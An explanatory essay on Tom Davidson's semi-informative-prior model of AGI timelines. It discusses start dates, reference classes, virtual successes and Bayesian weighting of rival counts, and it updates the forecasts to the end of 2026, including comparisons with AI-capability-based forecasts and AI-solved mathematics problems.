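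The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, made several attempts at producing bomb material but only one at the underlying physics. It separated uranium by gaseous diffusion, with electromagnets and by heat, and it produced plutonium in reactors. Trouble with the barriers for gaseous diffusion was little evidence about whether the electromagnets would work. But all the routes relied on a nuclear chain reaction, so they would all have failed if splitting an atom had not released enough neutrons to sustain one.

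AI laboratories may be in a similar position. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and any company could use it. OpenAI made the larger early bet on training transformers to predict text, while DeepMind was better known for systems that mastered games. If AGI needs much more computing than anyone can afford, these differences don't matter, and the laboratories' failures count roughly once. But if computing is sufficient and the remaining problem is finding the right training method, each laboratory that tries a different method adds a separate attempt.

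In the 5% example, in a year when the condition is known to hold, one programme has a 2% chance of success, ten have an 18% chance between them and a hundred have an 87% chance. If the condition is missing, adding programmes makes no difference. People who disagree about how many attempts rival laboratories are making are therefore partly disagreeing about whether the things all the laboratories need are already in place.

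## When the count of failures should begin

Most of the counts so far begin in 1956, although AGI did not exist in earlier years either. Starting there implies that the absence of AGI before 1956 provides almost no evidence about the chance of success afterwards. That could be because nobody was trying, or because everyone who tried lacked something essential that later became available.

The right start date can be hard to pick even when the whole history is known. In a discussion of Epoch AI's guide, a reader argued that the count for the light bulb should begin in the early 18th century, when inventors could perhaps have made one with immense effort. Humphry Davy made a wire glow in the early 19th century, and the first patent came about forty years before Edison's bulb. Depending on which of these dates is used, there were roughly 170, 75 or 40 years of failure before Edison succeeded.

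### The candidates

Davidson tested five start dates. The last two columns give his 2021 forecasts of AGI by the end of 2036, calculated with each calendar year as one trial and with one virtual success.

| Start date | What began around then | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | Efforts to automate parts of human work | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 1650 | Philosophers' attempts to represent rational thought in symbols | 3.3% | 2.3% |
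| 1945 | Digital computers | 8.4% | 4.1% |
| 1956 | AI as a research field | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| 2000 | Affordable computing comparable to the brain's | 12% | 4.8% |

The case for starting the count in 5000 BC is that AGI would automate all human work, so anyone who tried to automate some of it was working towards the same goal. The case for starting in 2000 is that earlier researchers had no machine that could match a brain.

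"Affordable" here means that $1 billion would buy 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. Changing either number would change the date. The price of computing fell about tenfold every six years between 1956 and 2020, so an estimate for the brain ten times higher would move the start to about 2006. The start would also be later if the count began when developers first used that much computing, rather than when they could have. Two weeks on the billion-dollar machine of 2000 would have supplied 10²¹ FLOP, but no developer used that much to train an AI system until about 2016.

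Someone who thinks only recent methods had a chance could start the count later. One option is 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and made deep learning the leading approach. Another is 2020, when GPT-3 showed what large-scale training could do.

### Giving early years less weight

Starting the count in 5000 BC gives a forecast of about 0.2% almost regardless of the first-trial probability, because the nearly 7,000 failures since then outweigh it. But as Epoch AI noted, this start date assumes that AGI was as likely in any ancient year as it is today. Technology advanced far more slowly then, so a year without AGI in the Bronze Age is much weaker evidence than one in the 1990s.

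Davidson corrected for this by weighting the years before 1956 in three ways. He scaled each set of weights so that an average year between 1956 and 2020 counted as one trial.

| Weight for each year | Trials from 5000 BC to 1956 | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 168 | 4.6% |
| Percentage growth of the world economy | 220 | 4.0% |
| Technological progress | 139 | 5.0% |

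He measured technological progress by the growth of income per person in France, which has good records and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. He considered this the most relevant of the three measures but also the least certain. Using income per person probably makes 139 too low, since progress in ancient times often made populations larger instead of richer.

With these weights, an ancient start date roughly halves the 8.9% forecast instead of almost eliminating it. Even a forecaster who begins with Laplace's 50% gets between 5.3% and 7.3%. Davidson concluded that an early start date alone could not justify a forecast below about 1%.

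The three methods agree partly because Davidson applied them only to the past but counted each year after 2020 as one trial. World population will be about 60% higher on average between 2021 and 2036 than it was between 1956 and 2020. If those sixteen years are counted as 26 trials to reflect this, the population method gives 7.3% instead of 4.6%. If French income per person grows half as fast as it did between 1956 and 2020, the same sixteen years count as only eight trials under the technology method, and the forecast falls from 5.0% to 2.6%.

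### An earlier start is the same as lower odds

With one virtual success, each failure adds 1 to N, the inverse of the first-trial probability. A forecaster who started in 5000 BC at 1/100 and counted 139 failures before 1956 therefore had the same beliefs in 1956 as one who started that year at 1/239.

(With v virtual successes, the 139 failures add 139/v to N, so v = 0.5 gives 1/378. A footnote in Davidson's report multiplies by v instead, which contradicts his own updating formula but makes no difference when v = 1.)

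Under the economic weights, a probability of 1/100 in 5000 BC falls to 1/320 by 1956. A forecaster who starts out fairly optimistic about AGI and counts the failures since ancient times therefore ends up close to Davidson's central estimate of 1/300. But a forecaster who has already lowered the probability because nobody built a thinking machine before 1956 should not also move the start date back, since that would count the same failures twice.

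Starting the count later has the same effect as raising the first-trial probability. For example, starting in 2000 with a first-trial probability of 1/100 is equivalent to starting in 1956 with 1/56. If the past projects used to set that probability also had hopeless early years, a forecaster who removes such years from AI's record should remove them from those projects too. The projects would then appear to have succeeded faster, which would also raise the first-trial probability.

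### When the date matters

The next table applies the formula to the ten years from 2027 through 2036, assuming that 2026 ends without AGI.

| Count starts at the end of | Failures by the end of 2026 | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 26 | 27% | 7.4% | 3.0% |
| 2012 | 14 | 40% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
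| 2020 | 6 | 59% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 2026 | 0 | 91% | 9.2% | 3.2% |

Under Laplace's rule, nearly all the doubt that AGI will arrive soon comes from past failures, so discarding them removes it. If the starting probability of success per trial is 1/100 or 1/300, most of the doubt is there before any failures are counted. At 1/300, discarding all seventy failures raises the forecast by less than one percentage point.

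An argument for discarding all the past failures appears in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum version of Davidson's summary. A reader pointed out that if an early AGI had been highly dangerous, people could not learn anything from not seeing one, because nobody would have survived to record the success. Even someone who accepts this argument gets a forecast of no more than 9.2% from a first-trial probability of 1/100.

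However, a late start can produce forecasts that no choice of starting odds could produce if the count began in 1956. With seventy failures since then, one virtual success and calendar years as trials, the chance that advanced AI arrives in the next ten years cannot exceed 10/80, or 12.5%. The same method can give 40% only if the count starts later.

The date matters more when trials are increases in research or computing. In Davidson's high case for research, the first-trial probability is 1/100 per typical year and AI research grows by 16% a year. Each calendar year then counts as about 3.5 years in a typical field, so moving the start from 1956 to 2000 removes 155 typical years of failure instead of 44. His forecast for 2036 rose from 15% to 25%. In his central case it rose only from 8% to 10%. (Work done before 2000 stays in the total from which later percentage increases are calculated.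 It no longer counts as failure, but later researchers still build on it.)

When a forecaster averages several versions of the model, a late start also leaves more weight on the optimistic ones. Davidson initially gave 50% weight each to his calendar count and a research count with 21% annual growth. By 2020, the lack of AGI had cut the research count's weight to 38% with a 1956 start, but only to 48% with a 2000 start. Davidson put most of the weight on late starts in his high overall forecast of 18%, 15% in his central forecast of 8%, and none in his low forecast of 1%.

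### Whether hardware explains the early failures

If no computer before 2000 could have run AGI, however good the program, then every earlier attempt was bound to fail for a reason that no longer applies. Those failures would not be evidence of how hard the rest of the problem is.

Suppose that, once the hardware is good enough, AGI has either a 10% or a 0.1% chance of arriving each year, and a forecaster in 1956 considers the two equally likely. If the hardware was already good enough in 1956, the 44 yearly failures by the end of 2000 cut the probability of the 10% case from 50% to 1%. If the hardware was still not good enough at the end of 2000, the forecaster should not count any of those failures, and the probability stays at 50%.

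But nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, and better algorithms can lower the amount. Perhaps a program that nobody thought of could have run on the machines of 1990. In that case, researchers lacked ideas as well as hardware, and they may still lack some of those ideas. A forecaster who gives even odds that hardware ruled out success until 2000 should still count the early failures, but for much less, and lower the probability of the easy case to 34%.

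### Dates chosen with hindsight

Davidson's isolated forecaster receives yearly reports on computing, and so could decide in 1956 to start counting failures once machines match the brain's computing power. People did think in these terms at the time. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to hold a convincing conversation, and predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program one to do so.

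The isolated forecaster could not choose 2012 in the same way, because that year stands out for how well deep learning worked afterwards, which the forecaster never hears about. Other years once looked like beginnings too. At the end of 1985, an enthusiast for expert systems could have started the count in 1980, when companies were beginning to adopt them. Laplace's rule would then have given a 63% chance of AGI by the end of 1995, compared with 25% if the count had started in 1956.

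Choosing 2012 because of recent progress brings that progress into a forecast that was supposed to leave it out. This does no harm if the forecaster says so and doesn't adjust the result for the same progress again. Suppose a forecaster with a first-trial probability of 1/100 thinks recent progress should double the odds of AGI by 2036. With a start date of 1956, this raises the chance from 5.6% to 10.6%. If the forecaster has already moved the start date to 2012 because of the same progress, doubling the odds counts that progress twice and raises the chance from 8.1% to 15%.

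Forecasters can avoid this by spreading weight over several start dates on grounds available in 1956. Suppose that in 1956 a forecaster gave equal weight to the view that AGI was already possible and the view that it would become possible only after another 56 years. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 under both views, seventy years without AGI shift the weights to 40% for the early start and 60% for the late one, because a long run of failures is less surprising if AGI was impossible at first. This shift uses no evidence from deep learning. The forecast for 2027 to 2036 is then 7.1%.

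Hindsight can also make a forecast too low. Davidson lowered Laplace's 50% first-trial probability because AGI is "highly ambitious". Another comment on the forum version of his summary objected that people know this because 65 years of work have not produced AGI, so he was counting those years twice, in the first-trial probability and again as failures. Davidson replied that AGI could fairly have been called highly ambitious even in 1956, since it would automate nearly all labour, and that he had struggled to find comparisons supporting a first-trial probability above 1/50. But he conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his range of 1/1000 to 1/100, in which case the range was too low.

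## Which past efforts set the starting odds

Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 makes AGI by 2036 about six times as likely in Davidson's model. A reader of Epoch AI's guide remarked that the model's results depend mostly on this number and the past cases behind it. Forecasters cannot observe a first-trial probability, so they estimate it from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and AGI resembles many different things.

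### One event, many classes

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a particular 60-year-old woman will live to 85. She smokes, she runs marathons and her parents lived into their nineties. Records for smokers give a lower chance than records for all 60-year-old women, and records for runners give a higher one. Each description the insurer adds makes the class fit her better but leaves fewer people in it, until she is the only member and there is no record to consult. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

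The philosopher Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argued in 2007 that the reference class problem, usually seen as a difficulty for people who define probability as frequency, also affects versions of the main rival accounts. He argued that the accounts that escape it don't explain clearly why anyone should act on a probability. He thinks part of the problem disappears once people accept that probabilities are always conditional on something. A woman who smokes and runs can have one chance of reaching 85 given that she smokes and another given that she runs, without contradiction. But she still has to pick one number when she buys a pension, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

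An insurer with a million customers has an easier reference class problem than someone forecasting AGI. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that someone who makes many predictions at once can use statistical tools to keep the problem small, although the tools can't identify the right class for any one individual. AGI is a single event, so these tools don't help its forecasters.

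Davidson responded by deriving a first-trial probability from each of several reference classes, then weighing them by how relevant they seemed. For example, if 25% of hard computer science problems were solved within 20 years, the first-trial probability would be 1/61. The table shows the first-trial probabilities from the four classes he used.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | Davidson's view of the class |
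|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields | Above 1/3000, with estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

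Davidson considered all four arguments fairly weak, and chose these classes because he could get meaningful numbers from them, not because they were the most relevant. The classes also suggest different odds. He notes in his summary that science has produced many impressive technologies, which makes AGI seem more likely, but that developments as transformative as AGI are very rare.

Using past cases still requires judgments about what counts as an attempt. Someone had to decide when each effort began, whether to include abandoned ones, and whether to count rival programmes as one case or several.

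### Ambitious goals of scientific fields

*Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to Davidson's report, lists examples of what research has achieved. The listed dates give eleven durations if DNA is counted twice. Their median is 75 years and their mean is 78.

| Achievement | Period | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1930–1945 | 15 |
| Understanding how DNA, RNA and proteins are related | 1927–1957 | 30 |
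| Discovery of most antibiotic classes used today | 1900–1962 | 62 |
| From no powered flight to a moon landing | 1900–1969 | 69 |
| From the first general-purpose digital computer to 3 billion internet users | 1945–2015 | 70 |
| Standard model of particle physics | 1895–1970 | 75 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880–1960 | 80 |
| Periodic table | 1789–1871 | 82 |
| Rapid sequencing and editing of DNA | 1927–2020 | 93 |
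| From the first solar panel to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881–2017 | 136 |
| From the first commercial steam engine to 80% of American power | 1712–1860 | 148 |

Taken at face value, these durations suggest a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. But four of them measure how long a technology took to spread after someone had built it, whereas Davidson defines AGI as arriving when the first such software exists. Dropping those four lowers the median only from 75 to 69 years.

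The start dates are a bigger problem. AGI's count starts when researchers announced the goal, but the counts for the past efforts don't. The bomb's fifteen years begin in 1930, when physicists did not know about the strong nuclear force and nobody was trying to build a bomb. Physicists discovered fission only at the end of 1938, less than seven years before the first test. For flight, the list starts in 1900 and ends with the moon landing. If the goal was a powered aeroplane, the Wright brothers reached it in 1903, 104 years after George Cayley sketched the modern design of fixed wings and a tail. The periodic table's count starts in 1789, when no chemist was working towards one.

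The list also contains only successes. The supplement acknowledges this and allows for it by cutting its conservative estimate from 1/100 to 1/300. This halves the chance of success within a century, from 50% to 25%, which is the same as assuming that for every effort like those on the list, there was another that could never have worked. If there were nine hopeless efforts for each promising one, the hundred-year chance would be 5% and the first-trial probability about 1/1900. Choosing between these figures would require a list of research programmes compiled when they began, including those that later failed, and the supplement does not have one.

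It does give two reasons to think AGI belongs with the successes. First, a trial only takes place in a year when a serious field makes a sustained effort, and people tend to give up on hopeless projects. Second, experts regard AGI as feasible. The isolated forecaster would know about the sustained effort but never sees the evidence for expert opinion, which comes from surveys published in 2017 and 2020. The tendency to give up also makes the list more biased, because a field that quits after thirty years should add thirty failures to a fair count but adds nothing to a list of achievements.

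The 1/300 figure also reflects other reasons for caution. AGI may be more ambitious than anything on the list, it may require thousands of specialised systems, and goals fixed in advance may fare worse than open-ended exploration. The lower bound of 1/3000 comes from the supplement's argument that it would be overconfident to give AGI less than a 3% chance in a century of sustained effort.

Eleven cases are also less evidence than they appear to be. Nine of them ended after 1940, when universities, industrial laboratories and government research budgets were all growing, so the ninth adds little to what the first eight show about how research does in less favourable times. If the eleven cases had an average correlation of 0.3, they would count as fewer than three independent cases under the formula for overlapping interviews.

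### Technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020

If Davidson's method works for AGI, it should also work for other technologies that scientific fields are trying to build. Davidson assumed ten of these were potentially transformative in 2020 and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive in ten years. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 and no failures so far, each would have a 10/109 chance of arriving within the decade, and the expected number of arrivals would be 0.92, which is above Davidson's 0.5.

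To bring that number down to 0.5, each technology needs a 5% chance over the decade. With one virtual success and n years of failure so far, this requires

10/(N − 1 + n + 10) = 1/20

so N + n must be 191. A field that had just started would need a first-trial probability of 1/191. One that had already failed for 90 years could have started at 1/101, because the failures would have lowered its chances since. Davidson's upper bound of 1/100 therefore fits fields that had been trying for about 90 years. His stricter bound of 1/300, which allows only 0.25 arrivals per decade, fits the same length of effort. If the average field had been trying for just 30 years, the bounds would be 1/161 and 1/361.

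The number of technologies on the list matters just as much. Nuclear fusion could be one entry or three, since research groups confine the fuel with tokamaks, stellarators or lasers. If splitting entries this way produced twenty technologies instead of ten, and the forecaster still expected 0.5 successes, the bound for fields with 90 years behind them would fall from 1/101 to 1/301.

This class is also biased against AGI. A list of things nobody had built by 2020 leaves out everything that research fields had already achieved. A similar list from 1956 could have included a moon landing, which came thirteen years later. Davidson thought the underlying test was highly relevant, since a method that predicts too many breakthroughs elsewhere can't be trusted on AGI, but he had very little confidence in the exact numbers.

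### Technologies that transformed society

Some people find AGI unrealistic simply because it would change society so much. Davidson quantified this objection by asking how often such changes happen. He assumed that there had been two (the farming and industrial revolutions are the obvious candidates) and that the chance of one in any year was proportional to that year's technological progress. The result, 1/130 a year, is an upper bound on the chance of AGI because the next transformative technology might be something else.

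As a plain success rate, 1/130 means two events in 260 years of progress at the modern pace. Without the adjustment for progress, two events in the roughly 12,000 years since farming began give a rate of about 1/6,000. The choice of trial changes the bound by a factor of more than forty.

The count of two is also debatable. People began farming independently in several places, including the Middle East, China and the Americas. Counting those three origins separately, along with the industrial revolution, gives four events and raises the bound to 1/65. But the three origins may share a cause, since they all followed the shift to a warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age. The industrial revolution started in one country and others copied it. The steam engine is also on the list of scientific achievements, so the two classes partly rely on the same history.

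If nothing in the past compares with AGI, the class has no data. Davidson accepted that this might be so, but still gave the class some weight because he thought technologies with a larger impact tend to be harder to develop. Farming is an awkward example for that view because nobody planted seeds with the aim of transforming society.

### Mathematical conjectures

The best data come from mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when mathematicians proposed and resolved them, and updated the list in 2020. The group used a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a method from medical statistics that counts an unsolved conjecture as a failure for as long as it has been open. The record therefore includes abandoned and unfinished efforts, which the list of scientific achievements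 leaves out.

The share of conjectures still open fell by half about every 117 years, so an open conjecture had a yearly chance of ln 2/117, or about 1/170, of being resolved.

Bergal warns of several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated rate of solution too high. They may also remember a conjecture because it was hard, which would make the rate too low for conjectures in general. The count of years starts when someone states the conjecture, whether or not anyone then works on it. Davidson ranked this class last, even though it had data, because he doubted that solving a conjecture is much like building AGI.

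He used no formula to combine the four classes. He preferred the higher end of his range of 1/1000 to 1/100, and added "perhaps higher" to his central choice of 1/300. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. Without the supplement's downward adjustment for selection bias, the central figure could easily have been 1/100, which would have more than doubled the forecast for 2036.

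### What the variation between cases implies

The cases should also affect the number of virtual successes, as Hájek and another reviewer, Jeremy Strasser, suggested to Davidson. The number should be low if AGI might belong to several classes and difficulty varies both between and within those classes.

The mathematics of the prior makes this precise, although Davidson did not calculate v this way. When the chances are small,

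v ≈ (mean chance/standard deviation of the chance)²

Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of AGI is equally likely to be 1/50, 1/170, 1/300 or 1/3000, all of which are among Davidson's estimates and bounds. The mean is 1/135 and the standard deviation is 1.02 times the mean, so v is 0.96, close to Davidson's preferred value of 1. But this ignores variation within each class. If the yearly chances within each class also have a standard deviation about equal to their average, v falls to 0.32, below his range of 0.5 to 1, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 7.4% to 4.4%.

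Real data on the variation within classes are hard to interpret. The eleven achievements took between 15 and 148 years, a narrower spread than the rule of succession would predict, though the supplement treats it as a sign of deep uncertainty. With a median of 75 years and one virtual success, the rule implies that a quarter of all projects would take more than 225 years. Even if every project had the same known yearly chance of success, an eighth would take that long. None of the eleven did, perhaps because most projects that need three centuries are still unfinished and so can't be on the list.

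The conjectures pose a similar puzzle. If they varied a lot in difficulty, mathematicians would solve the easy ones first, and the yearly rate of solutions would fall as a group of conjectures aged. AI Impacts found that a constant rate fits well, which, taken literally, implies a very high v. But the number of mathematicians has grown enormously, and their extra effort could have offset a decline in the rate.

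### The classes that reviewers suggested

Davidson's reviewers proposed other classes, but he did not calculate the odds they would imply. One was extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. This class would push the odds down sharply. If people have held each of these six ambitions for about 2,000 years and achieved only the moon flight, the yearly success rate is about 1/12,000. But Davidson's requirement of a serious scientific field would exclude most of those years. Counted from President Kennedy's announcement of the goal in 1961, the moon flight took eight years.

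Another suggestion was to use the time between the first idea for a technology and when it was first built. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in 1837, and the first electronic one followed 108 years later. If the chance of success reaches 50% after 108 years, the first-trial probability is 1/109, well above Davidson's central choice. Flight took more than 2,000 years, from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers, which would give a probability far below Davidson's choice. Both cases are successes, so this class also needs a correction for selection bias.

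Including hard business problems among the past efforts would probably raise the starting odds, because companies tend to choose problems they hope to solve within a few years. The increase would be smaller if the list also included projects that companies quietly dropped.

Two further suggestions replace the arrival of AGI with a measurable milestone. One is the automation of 90% of present-day jobs. About three-quarters of American workers were on farms in 1800 and about 2% in 2000, so a comparable change has previously taken up to two centuries. This precedent would suggest odds fairly close to Davidson's, but with little chance of success in the early decades, because automation builds up gradually. The other milestone is a given size of the world economy, and whether it raises or lowers the odds depends on the size chosen.

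### The conjecture class in 2026

Recent events allow a test of the 1/170 figure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. At 1/170 a year, the expected number of resolutions was about 0.3 (100 × 1/2 × 1/170).

AI Impacts took its list of conjectures from Wikipedia, including many that mathematicians had solved long ago, and measured how long each had been open. djbinder instead ranked problems by how often research papers mention them, which favours problems that many people still care about. AI companies look for such problems, and one mathematics blog says an open problem list is now "a bullseye painted on your field", so the problems on djbinder's list would have attracted more attempts than an ordinary conjecture.

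But these differences can't explain a gap of about a hundredfold, because the problems on djbinder's list had also been solved slowly until then. Fewer than 32 were solved between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in one year. At a rate of 1/170 per problem per year, about 20 of a hundred problems would be solved over those 34 years, which is consistent with that record.

The number of attempts in a year has changed. *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, by the mathematician Dave Anderson (2026), describes how someone can now give a language model a link to an open problem, add a few words of encouragement and wait an hour or two. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result in OpenAI's October release took one model about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Previously, a specialist might have spent a year on one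 of these problems.

If each attempt had kept its old chance of success, people and machines together would have needed about 130 times as many attempts as before to solve 32 of 100 problems in half a year. The ease of making attempts doesn't fully explain the increase, because anyone could already put an open problem to a language model a few years earlier, when, djbinder recalls, people were mocking the models for failing to multiply numbers consistently. The number of attempts and the chance of success per attempt both rose, and a rate per calendar year leaves out both changes.

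Calculating a success rate per attempt requires a record of failures, which companies do not always publish. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The announcement would have looked the same whether it had tried ten problems or a thousand. The October release did give the number of problems tried, about 4,000. According to Leech and colleagues, only 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, so the rate of complete success was about 6%.

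The number of problems on a list also depends on how related problems are counted. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking made by language models, lists a subproblem or generalisation separately if it has enough mathematical interest, so one proof can resolve two entries. Merging related problems would produce fewer cases and fewer successes from the same mathematics.

The successes also share sources beyond the models themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. The trick and two papers that used it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer says "could not be farther apart". If the model had not learned the trick, it might have failed on both.

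How much the 32 solutions should change a forecast therefore depends on whether they count as 32 successes or one. Suppose a forecaster starts with one virtual success in 170 virtual trials and counts one problem open for one year as a trial. A hundred problems open for six months add about 50 trials. Counting 32 separate successes raises the yearly chance from 1/170 to (1 + 32)/(170 + 50), or 15%. Counting them as one event, the arrival of models that can do this kind of work, raises it only to 2/220, or 0.9%.

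For the 68 problems still open, even 15% may be too low, because the models are still available and each attempt takes few resources. But 15% would be far too high for someone using conjectures to judge how long an ambitious project like AGI takes, because the 32 solutions are mostly evidence of a single change in how people do mathematics.

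## How the different counts have fared

Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI arriving by 2036 when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing. When he combined these estimates, he gave less weight to any count under which AGI should probably have arrived by 2020.

### Weighing rival counts against the record

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to the calendar count and to an aggressive compute count, in which one doubling of computing is worth as much as one doubling of research. The compute count gave AGI a 76% chance of arriving by the end of 2020, and the calendar count gave it 18%. AGI did not arrive, an outcome to which they had given chances of 24% and 82%. By Bayes' theorem, the new weight on the compute count is

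(0.5 × 0.24)/(0.5 × 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.82) = 23%

With a $100 billion training run by 2036, the combined forecast is 8.3%. It would have been 13% if the weights had stayed equal.

The hypothesis that AGI is impossible gains weight in the same way. If it starts at 20% and the aggressive compute count gets the other 80%, it rises to 50% by 2020, which lowers the forecast for 2036 from 22% to 11%. If the other 80% goes instead to the calendar count with a first-trial probability of 1/10, the weight on impossibility rises to 67%. Davidson found such large shifts implausible and took them as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

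He first thought that forecasters could leave the weights fixed, but found that this leads to contradictions. In his example, Alex has two theories about a red button and thinks them equally likely. Either each press has a 50% chance of making a sound, or the button never makes one. With fixed weights, Alex gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound, so the chance of three silent presses is 0.75³, or 42%. But Alex also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so three silent presses must be at least 50% likely.

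If Alex instead shifts weight towards the second theory after each silent press, the chances of a sound on the three presses are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/10. The chance of three silent presses is then 56%, which matches the average of the two theories. Someone who bet on the fixed-weight figures could make a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

### How Davidson reached 8%

Davidson combined the counts three times, with cautious, central and aggressive inputs.

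| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Annual growth of research | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest training run by 2036 | Not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
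| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition. He considered the low and high estimates quite extreme, because each is cautious or aggressive about several inputs at once.

The 8% also includes the chance that AGI would arrive between 2021 and 2025. Some readers in 2021 thought they could rule that out by looking at the AI systems of the time, so Davidson recalculated the forecast assuming that AGI had not arrived by 2025. It fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, which means nearly half of the original probability came from the first five years.

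### Six more years without AGI

If 2026 ends without AGI, the central calendar count gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, down from 4.2% in 2021. Almost all of the fall comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen. The chance of AGI within the next sixteen years barely changed, from 4.22% at the end of 2020 to 4.16% at the end of 2026. AI progressed rapidly over those six years, but the calendar count does not factor in that progress.

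The research count, still assuming 11% annual growth, gives 5.0% for the same ten years.

Updating the compute count is harder because companies rarely publish how much computing their largest models used. Davidson's assumptions about prices imply that a $100 million training run in 2036 would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a $1 billion run 7 × 10²⁷ and a $100 billion run 7 × 10²⁹. If the largest run has grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-3 appeared in mid-2020, matching the recent growth rate for notable models, it would have passed 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2025, about ten years earlier than in Davidson's conservative case. It would reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026 and pass 7 × 10²⁷ in mid-2027. With threefold growth, the largest run would not reach 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP until mid-2027, while with fivefold growth it would already have passed 7 × 10²⁷.

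Computing grew 4.1-fold a year, so it doubled about 13 times in these six years, more than the 11 doublings the conservative case allowed for all sixteen years. The next table therefore uses Davidson's aggressive case, which assumes a $100 billion run by 2036.

| Source of the starting odds | AGI by 2036, as seen in 2021 | As seen at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Research count, X = 5 | 12% | 5% |
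| Lifetime anchor | 16% | 6% |
| Evolution anchor | 22% | 8% |
| Even spread from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 29% | 13% |
| Average | 20% | 8% |

All four forecasts fell by more than half. In 2021 the aggressive case allowed for 21 more doublings. About 13 have since happened without producing AGI, leaving eight. Faster growth in computing raises the forecast only if it raises the level that developers eventually reach. If 4.1-fold growth continued until 2036, the first row would give 11% instead of 5%, but at Davidson's prices the last training run would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars.

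Davidson's central mixture can be updated in the same way. Even if the largest run in 2036 costs $100 billion instead of his $1 billion, the combined forecast at the end of 2026 is about 4%. (The same method gives 7.3% for 2021, close to the 7.5% that Davidson rounded to 8%.)

### Forecasts based on what AI can do

Forecasters who look at the abilities of AI systems have moved the other way. The AI Futures Project, a research group, regularly publishes its members' forecasts. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The date moved partly because the length of programming task that AI could complete had been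 doubling faster than they had expected.

This method has its own problem with units. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They therefore added forecasts based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and on AI companies' revenue, but their predicted dates changed little.

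In November the group's forecasts changed sharply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. They now expect that in 2027 an AI company will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

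One of the simple models consulted was Davidson's, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can sustain rapid progress by improving its own software, without more hardware.

For comparison, the updated version of Davidson's 2021 mixture gives AGI about a 0.7% chance of arriving in 2027. The two milestones differ somewhat, since outperforming top experts is harder than matching an ordinary human, but Davidson also required AGI to cost no more than human labour. Ignoring these differences, a forecaster who began at 0.7% would need evidence from AI's abilities that was about 75 to 260 times as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't to reach 35–65%.

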